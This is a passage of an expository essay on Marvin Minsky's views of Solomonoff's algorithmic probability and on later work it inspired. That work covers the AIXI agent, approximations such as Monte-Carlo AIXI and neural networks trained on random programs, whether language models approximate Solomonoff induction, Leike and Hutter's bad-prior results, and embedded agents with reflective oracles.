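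In the sentence where Minsky expressed doubt, "it" most naturally refers to the theory of induction, which he had just praised. It could also refer to the turn toward statistics, because a moment earlier he had said that in some sense Solomonoff started "the modern direction", without making clear which direction he meant. On either reading, Minsky was not recommending the theory as a research program. He wanted to bring back the 1956 paper, with its patterns and templates. Grace Solomonoff took him to be siding with symbolic AI, and headed the passage "Marvin says nice things about Ray, still prefers GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI").

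Minsky's dislike of statistical learning doesn't necessarily count against algorithmic probability. A method that only computes correlations can miss a regularity that a short program captures easily, such as the binary digits of pi. Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs, so they can include the symbolic structure that Minsky found lacking in neural networks. But algorithmic probability is also a theory of probability. In 1956, Minsky mainly took the use of symbols from his friend's work, and Solomonoff spent decades urging AI researchers to use probability while most of them preferred logic.

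### How often did he say it?

Minsky is known to have praised the theory three times late in life, at the panel, in the interview and at the round table, all within about a year and a half. The memorial note is not a fourth occasion, because the ideas it credits are those of 1956.

Minsky said twice that everybody should learn the theory, but both times in the same short remark at the festival. The ranking after Gödel also comes only from that remark. Hutter, Zenil and his co-authors, and Chaitin all report the same event, so their accounts do not show that he said either thing on any other occasion.

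He also did not require his own students to learn the theory. In the fall of 2011 he taught a course at MIT centered on two of his books, *The Society of Mind* and *The Emotion Machine*, according to the syllabus in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Society of Mind* (2011). The course had no prerequisites, though students had to read *The Society of Mind* in advance. Minsky may have talked about Solomonoff in a lecture, but the syllabus gives no evidence that he was campaigning for the theory.

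### Minsky's own program

*The Emotion Machine* (2006) contains Minsky's last full account of how to build an intelligent machine. Its central idea is that people are resourceful because they have many ways to think and can switch when one fails. In a draft of its eighth chapter, Minsky (2005) uses the example of judging distance. People can compare an object's apparent size with its known size, notice which of two objects overlaps the other, or use the difference between the images in their two eyes. They can also go by texture, haze, motion or the focus of the lens, or remember where the object was. Each method often fails. Focusing works only at close range, and knowing the usual size of a cup is misleading if the cup is a toy. Because people have so many methods, they rarely make fatal mistakes.

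Minsky treated learning in the same way, as a single word for many different processes, including adding new rules, finding better search techniques, changing descriptions, making new kinds of analogies and learning to suppress mistakes. He then quoted the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that every inference from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past. Many of Solomonoff's admirers think his theory solves this problem. Minsky replied only that learning requires a "suitably uniform universe", and moved on to how people learn so much from a single example.

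Minsky's and Solomonoff's approaches differ widely on what Minsky called credit assignment, the problem of deciding which features of an experience a learner should remember. A rule with too many conditions may never apply again, because no two situations are exactly alike, while a rule with too few will apply where it shouldn't. Solomonoff's theory handles this trade-off with one formula. Unnecessary conditions make a program longer and reduce its weight, and a rule that is too loose gives the observed data a lower probability. Minsky instead proposed several processes working together. The learner would choose a good way to represent the situation, pick out the thoughts that had helped, vary features in mental experiments, and link the new knowledge to situations in which it might be useful.

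Solomonoff's theory also keeps many hypotheses at once, but it weighs them all by the same rule, while Minsky wanted a system that would choose among different methods. He told NOVA on November 3, 2010 that researchers "mustn't look for a magic bullet". He said they should look for 20 or 30 ways to solve different kinds of problems, and build a higher-level device that recognizes the kind of problem and chooses a method. He complained that a typical researcher has one idea, such as a new way to use statistics, and tries to solve every problem with it, which he called "a disease that has spread through my profession". He conceded that each of these researchers was improving a particular method, and that somebody might one day combine the methods.

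Minsky repeated this view in *I want an anti-fad fad*, another part of the January 2011 interview. He said that there are many nice simple theories of how to make a machine smarter, but that none of them can solve very wide classes of problems. He included prediction machines among these theories, and thought each was good for some problems and not for others. He wanted more people to be funded for five or ten years to develop theories of how to combine other theories.

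### Foundation, change of mind or provocation?

That request is hard to reconcile with telling everybody to spend their lives on approximations to a single theory. Given the order of the statements, Minsky could have changed his mind between June 2010 and 2011, but there is little other evidence that he did. He had rejected "all simple, unitary notions" of intelligence as early as 1961, argued for many methods in the 2005 draft, and criticized single-method research only five months after the panel. In the January interview, he praised Solomonoff's idea and dismissed simple theories at most three days apart, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two.

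Chaitin offered another explanation when he repeated Minsky's advice in 2021, remarking that "he likes to be provocative". This is plausible, since Minsky was speaking at the end of an unruly public discussion, and nobody could expect everyone in the audience to work on approximating an incomputable function. However, Chaitin was commenting on the advice that everybody should work on the problem, not on Minsky's praise for the theory. Minsky also praised the theory in a quiet interview and among friends, where he had less reason to provoke anyone, and he had taken a serious interest in it since 1960.

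Most of the evidence suggests that Minsky regarded algorithmic probability as a foundation, which he thought defined good prediction and settled some old philosophical questions, but which he didn't expect to show how to build a mind. This fits his talk of "the foundations of probability", his top-down order of work, and the doubt he expressed at the round table. It doesn't explain his confidence at the festival that approximations would outperform every existing predictor. He could have believed that and still considered such a predictor only one of the 20 or 30 methods a mind needs, but then "the rest of their lives" was an exaggeration.

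## What became of the approximations and idealized agents built on the theory?

Researchers were approximating algorithmic probability and designing agents that use it long before Minsky praised the theory at a festival panel in 2010. Solomonoff presented much of *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on practical search methods, at a workshop in 1984. Hutter introduced the idealized agent AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000. The first practical approximation to AIXI appeared online in September 2009, nine months before the panel.

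Minsky's remark therefore didn't start this work, and researchers have mostly quoted it to show that their subject matters. Hutter put it near the top of his web page, and Zenil and colleagues used it in 2017 to introduce estimates of a kind they were already making. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, quoted Minsky's ranking of the theory after Gödel's work in a footnote and called him "the father of AI". *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) lists the panel among its references. Zenil (2020) exaggerated the remark in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, writing that Minsky had called algorithmic probability perhaps the most important theory "for applications", although at the panel Minsky spoke of practical use only as something still to come.

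In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) complained that early AI had chosen the wrong foundation, deductive logic, and named Minsky among the dominant figures with whom Solomonoff could not compete. Hutter conceded that this account was a caricature, and it leaves out Minsky's early accounts of the theory. But Minsky did spend most of his career promoting a rival approach.

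### How AIXI chooses an action

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that the predictor cannot affect. AIXI extends it to an agent whose actions affect what happens next. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a number called the reward. It tries to maximize its total reward up to some final step m. Its hypotheses are again programs on a reference machine, but each program now reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, so each one is a possible environment.

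To choose an action, AIXI keeps every program that would have printed its percepts so far, given its actions so far, and weights each one by 2^(−length). For every possible plan, it adds up the total reward under each program, multiplied by that program's weight. A plan can include conditions, such as taking one action if a light turns green and another if it turns red. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, drops the programs that predicted something else and plans again.

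With a for actions, e for percepts and r for rewards, the formula for the action at step t is

aₜ = argmax over aₜ of Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the last sum covers the programs p that print the percepts e₁ to eₘ when they read the actions a₁ to aₘ. "Argmax" picks the action that gives the largest value. The alternating maximums and sums mean that the agent expects to choose the best action at every later step and averages over the percepts it might receive.

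Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so their shares of the total are 0.8 and 0.2. Action A yields a reward of 1 only in the first environment, and action B yields a reward of 3 only in the second. With one step left, A's expected reward is 0.8 and B's is 0.6, so AIXI chooses A. If B's reward were 5, its expected reward would be 1.0 and AIXI would choose B, even though B would probably yield nothing.

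A small change to the example shows how AIXI explores. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 in both environments, and B again gives 3 in the second only. With one step left, A is better, with an expected reward of 1 against 0.6 for B. With three steps left, taking A every time gives a total of 3. Trying B first reveals which environment the agent is in. In the first, the agent gets nothing from B and then 2 from A, while in the second it gets 9 by staying with B. The expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9, or 3.4, so AIXI tries B. The formula has no separate rule for exploration, because the value of a plan already includes the value of the information it provides.

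*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this weighted average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

AIXI is incomputable, like the predictor inside it. Hutter's first paper also described a version limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. This version is computable, but it needs roughly t · 2^l steps for each action. For programs of up to 100 bits, that is about 10^30 times t, which makes it useless in practice.

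### Did practical approximations beat existing predictors?

Minsky said at the festival that practical approximations should predict better than anything available in 2010. The most direct way to approximate the theory is to search for short programs that fit the data. Solomonoff recommended a search method Levin published in 1973. It gives each candidate program a share of computing time in proportion to its probability, and doubles the total time until one succeeds. If the right candidate has probability p and takes time t to test, the search takes at most a small multiple of t/p. That is close to the best possible for someone who knows nothing else about the problem, but the search can still be hopelessly long. A 50-bit program has a probability of 2^(−50), so if testing it takes one second, t/p is about 36 million years.

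Solomonoff's answer was to put everything known about a problem, including heuristics, into the probabilities, so that good candidates are tried early. This was close to Minsky's conclusion in 1962 that a practical induction machine would need heuristics. His approach also leaves much of the work to whoever supplies that knowledge.

Zenil and his collaborators avoid long searches with their coding theorem method, which runs a large collection of very small Turing machines and counts how often each string comes out. If one in 1,024 of the machines that halt outputs a particular string, that string's estimated probability is 2^(−10) and its estimated complexity is 10 bits. The method works only for short strings, so the block decomposition method cuts longer ones into short blocks and adds up their estimates. Repeated blocks add very little to the total.

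In the 2017 paper that quotes Minsky, Zenil and colleagues compared the output of four types of machine, from simple finite-state devices to full Turing machines. The more powerful the machines, the more closely their estimates agreed. Algorithmic probability accounted for up to 60 percent of the bias toward simple strings, even in the weakest type. This is evidence that the theory describes something real about simple computations, but it doesn't support Minsky's forecast, because the experiment compared distributions of strings and did not test a predictor against others on new data.

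Zenil argues that the approximations have practical value because ordinary compression programs detect little besides repetition, so they miss regularities such as the digits of pi. In his 2020 review, he argued that the coding theorem method does considerably better in certain cases. But the advantage shrinks for long strings, and in the worst case the block method measures only the statistics of the symbols.

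#### An agent that learned small games

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) presented the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. AIXI is impossible to run because it averages over all programs and examines every plan. The paper's agent instead uses context tree weighting to average over models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates random futures and concentrates on the actions that look most promising.

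The same agent learned tic-tac-toe, a version of Pacman and Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter wrote in 2012 that this success finally answered the criticism that his approach was only a theory. It did show that the formula could guide the design of a working program, but the games were small, and the agent's models could not represent most programs. *From AGI to ASI* still described algorithms of this kind as impractical in 2026.

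#### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind that included Hutter, tried to teach Solomonoff induction to neural networks. The team generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. The networks then learned to predict the programs' output one symbol at a time from sequences of up to 256 symbols. Since the output of random programs defines algorithmic probability, a network that predicted such data perfectly would match a time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor.

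The team trained five types of network in three sizes, and larger networks generally did better. Context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for data from limited-memory sources, and the largest Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched it on such data. On the output of random programs, all the networks did better than a rough benchmark based on the length of the program that produced each sequence, even though they never saw the programs. Transformers trained only on this output also improved slightly on 15 unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

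The same Transformers failed when the sequences grew from 256 symbols to 1,024. A predictor that had learned the underlying programs would have done better on the longer sequences, because it would have had more evidence. The team said it could not guarantee that its networks were universal in Solomonoff's sense. Its experiments show that random programs are useful training data, but they don't show that this training produces a better predictor than existing methods.

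*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a more recent system, inspired directly by the theory, that uses a neural network to approximate the ideal compressor. The paper traces the original idea to the Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing a file of Wikipedia text as much as possible.

### Are language models approximations to the theory?

Large language models are now the strongest general predictors of text. Engineers developed them by training ever larger neural networks on human writing, not by approximating Solomonoff's formula. Researchers later offered his theory as a possible explanation of why the models work so well.

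Language models are trained to reduce their log loss. If the training data come from many sources, a perfectly trained model behaves like a Bayesian average over those sources, each weighted by how common it is. If the sources were programs with weights of 2^(−length), that average would be Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples could be a sign that they roughly approximate it. But the sources of human text are not weighted by program length, so a language model could be an excellent Bayesian predictor for reasons unrelated to Solomonoff's prior.

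Real training is also imperfect, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much that matters. Suppose a predictor matches the ideal one except after one opening sequence, which has a probability of one in a million. After that sequence, it gives each of the next 1,000 bits a probability of one half. Its expected log loss rises by at most a thousandth of a bit, but in an environment that always begins with that sequence, it does no better than chance for the next 1,000 bits.

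Li and Teng proved that this pattern is general. If η is the predictor's excess log loss and w is the prior weight of an environment, the extra squared error in that environment can be as large as a constant times η/w. Averaged over environments by prior weight, it is at most about 0.7η. A model can therefore do very well on average and badly in rare cases. The choice of reference machine also matters more for approximations. If translating between two machines takes c bits, switching from one to the other can multiply the effect of η by up to 4^c, or about a million when c is 10.

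Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that language models do not approximate Solomonoff induction. They tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences from a known set of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has already appeared. A Bayesian average that gave this code a tenth of its weight could never trail it by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, the best model trailed the code by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

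These results are strong evidence that the tested models don't behave like a Bayesian average with that much weight on the simple code, but weaker evidence against the broader comparison. Over 256 symbols, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a Bayesian average would if it gave the code a weight between roughly 1/100 and 1/8,000. Models trained on human text may also have learned little about such artificial sequences, and Li and Teng's theorem allows large errors in rare environments. The results also don't cover the strongest systems. Zenil and colleagues say that Fable and Astra add symbolic methods and are no longer purely statistical language models.

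Minsky's forecast has not come true in its most natural sense. Predictors have improved enormously since 2010, but no method that started from algorithmic probability has become the best general predictor. The forecast has come true only if language models count as approximations to the theory, and those models are neural networks, the approach Minsky had given up in the 1950s.

### Can a bad reference machine ruin AIXI?

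A poor choice of reference machine adds at most a fixed amount to a predictor's error bound. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no comparable protection. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data can correct a bad prior, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes and may never take the one that would show its prior was wrong.

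Their main example starts with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They construct a prior that gives most of its weight to an environment with a trap. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves just like the ordinary average over programs, so the agent never sees any evidence against the trap. After the first deviation, the environment gives no reward ever again, a state they call "hell".

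Suppose the average reward must lie between 0 and 1, and the trap has ten times the weight of the ordinary average. Disobeying can earn a reward only if there is no trap. The probability of that is 1/11, so the expected reward for disobeying is at most about 0.09. AIXI will then do nothing as long as it expects this to earn more than 0.1. In a second example, an unusual reference machine randomly scrambles the agent's actions throughout its lifetime. All actions then have the same expected reward, so AIXI has no reason to prefer any of them. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that prevents the time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

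These results undermine Hutter's claim in 2000 that his theory had no parameters and described the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The Legg-Hutter measure also depends on a reference machine. With a suitable machine, any computable policy can score close to the maximum, while an AIXI built on a different machine scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory".

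One reply is that nobody would choose such strange machines. In the scrambling example, the shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime, and Leike and Hutter call that machine unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so this reply relies on judgement. A better response is to make the agent explore more, or to make it optimistic about actions it has not tried. An agent that sometimes disobeys will discover that there is no hell. This solves much of the problem, but the repaired agent no longer simply maximizes expected reward under its prior, which made AIXI optimal. Exploration could also be disastrous in an environment that does contain a trap.

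### Can AIXI understand that it is part of the world?

AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. Nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A real machine is an embedded agent. Its hardware obeys the same physical laws as everything else, and events in the world can damage or reprogram it.

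Minsky had raised a similar issue in 1961, in the part of his survey right after his account of Solomonoff's theory. He wrote that if a creature's actions affect its environment, its internal model of the world must include "some representation of the creature itself". But a complete model of the creature would have to contain the model, which would contain another model, and so on. He concluded that the nested models "must lose detail and finally vanish". He still didn't think this made self-knowledge impossible, since Turing had shown that a general-purpose machine with enough storage can answer questions about a description of itself.

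Minsky predicted that a machine without a good theory of its own thinking would describe itself as having a mind and a body. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after the philosopher René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate. Unlike Minsky's machine, which has a two-part model of itself, AIXI has hypotheses only about its environment.

AIXI cannot simply add itself to its list of hypotheses, because the list contains only environments that programs can at least approximate from below, and AIXI cannot be approximated that way. For the same reason, an environment that contains a second AIXI is not on the list, so the usual guarantee of learning does not apply when two such agents interact.

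Wyeth and Hutter studied the most obvious repair, which they call joint AIXI and which applies algorithmic probability to the whole history, including the agent's own actions. They proved that it can fail in a very simple environment, where each reward equals the action the agent has just chosen, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The rescaling that Solomonoff introduced to make probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for environments without randomness. The failure also requires a specially chosen sequence of actions, which joint AIXI might never take, so it is still unclear how serious the problem is in practice.

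They prefer an approach that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2015. It gives programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. If a definite answer would cause a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. An agent with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can include itself and others like it among its hypotheses.

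*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans, Nasser, Hutter and colleagues, builds on this idea with agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent's actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

This changes how the agents behave in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In one version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the other player's choice as fixed will always defect. An agent that thinks its opponent has a 90 percent chance of making the same choice expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree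 about whether this is rational, since choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other player to do so. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is, because an embedded agent should use everything it knows about agents like itself.

They also show that the universal prior encourages this kind of reasoning. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes only those 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use them twice. A universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits. The prior therefore gives far more weight to the universe with two copies.

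The agents of Meulemans and colleagues meet Minsky's requirement that a model of the world should include its owner, but they are still idealized. Wyeth and Hutter consider the need for unlimited computing power the one serious limitation of agents with reflective oracles. A real machine has limited memory, so it still has to select which details to leave out of its model of itself, as Minsky saw in 1961.
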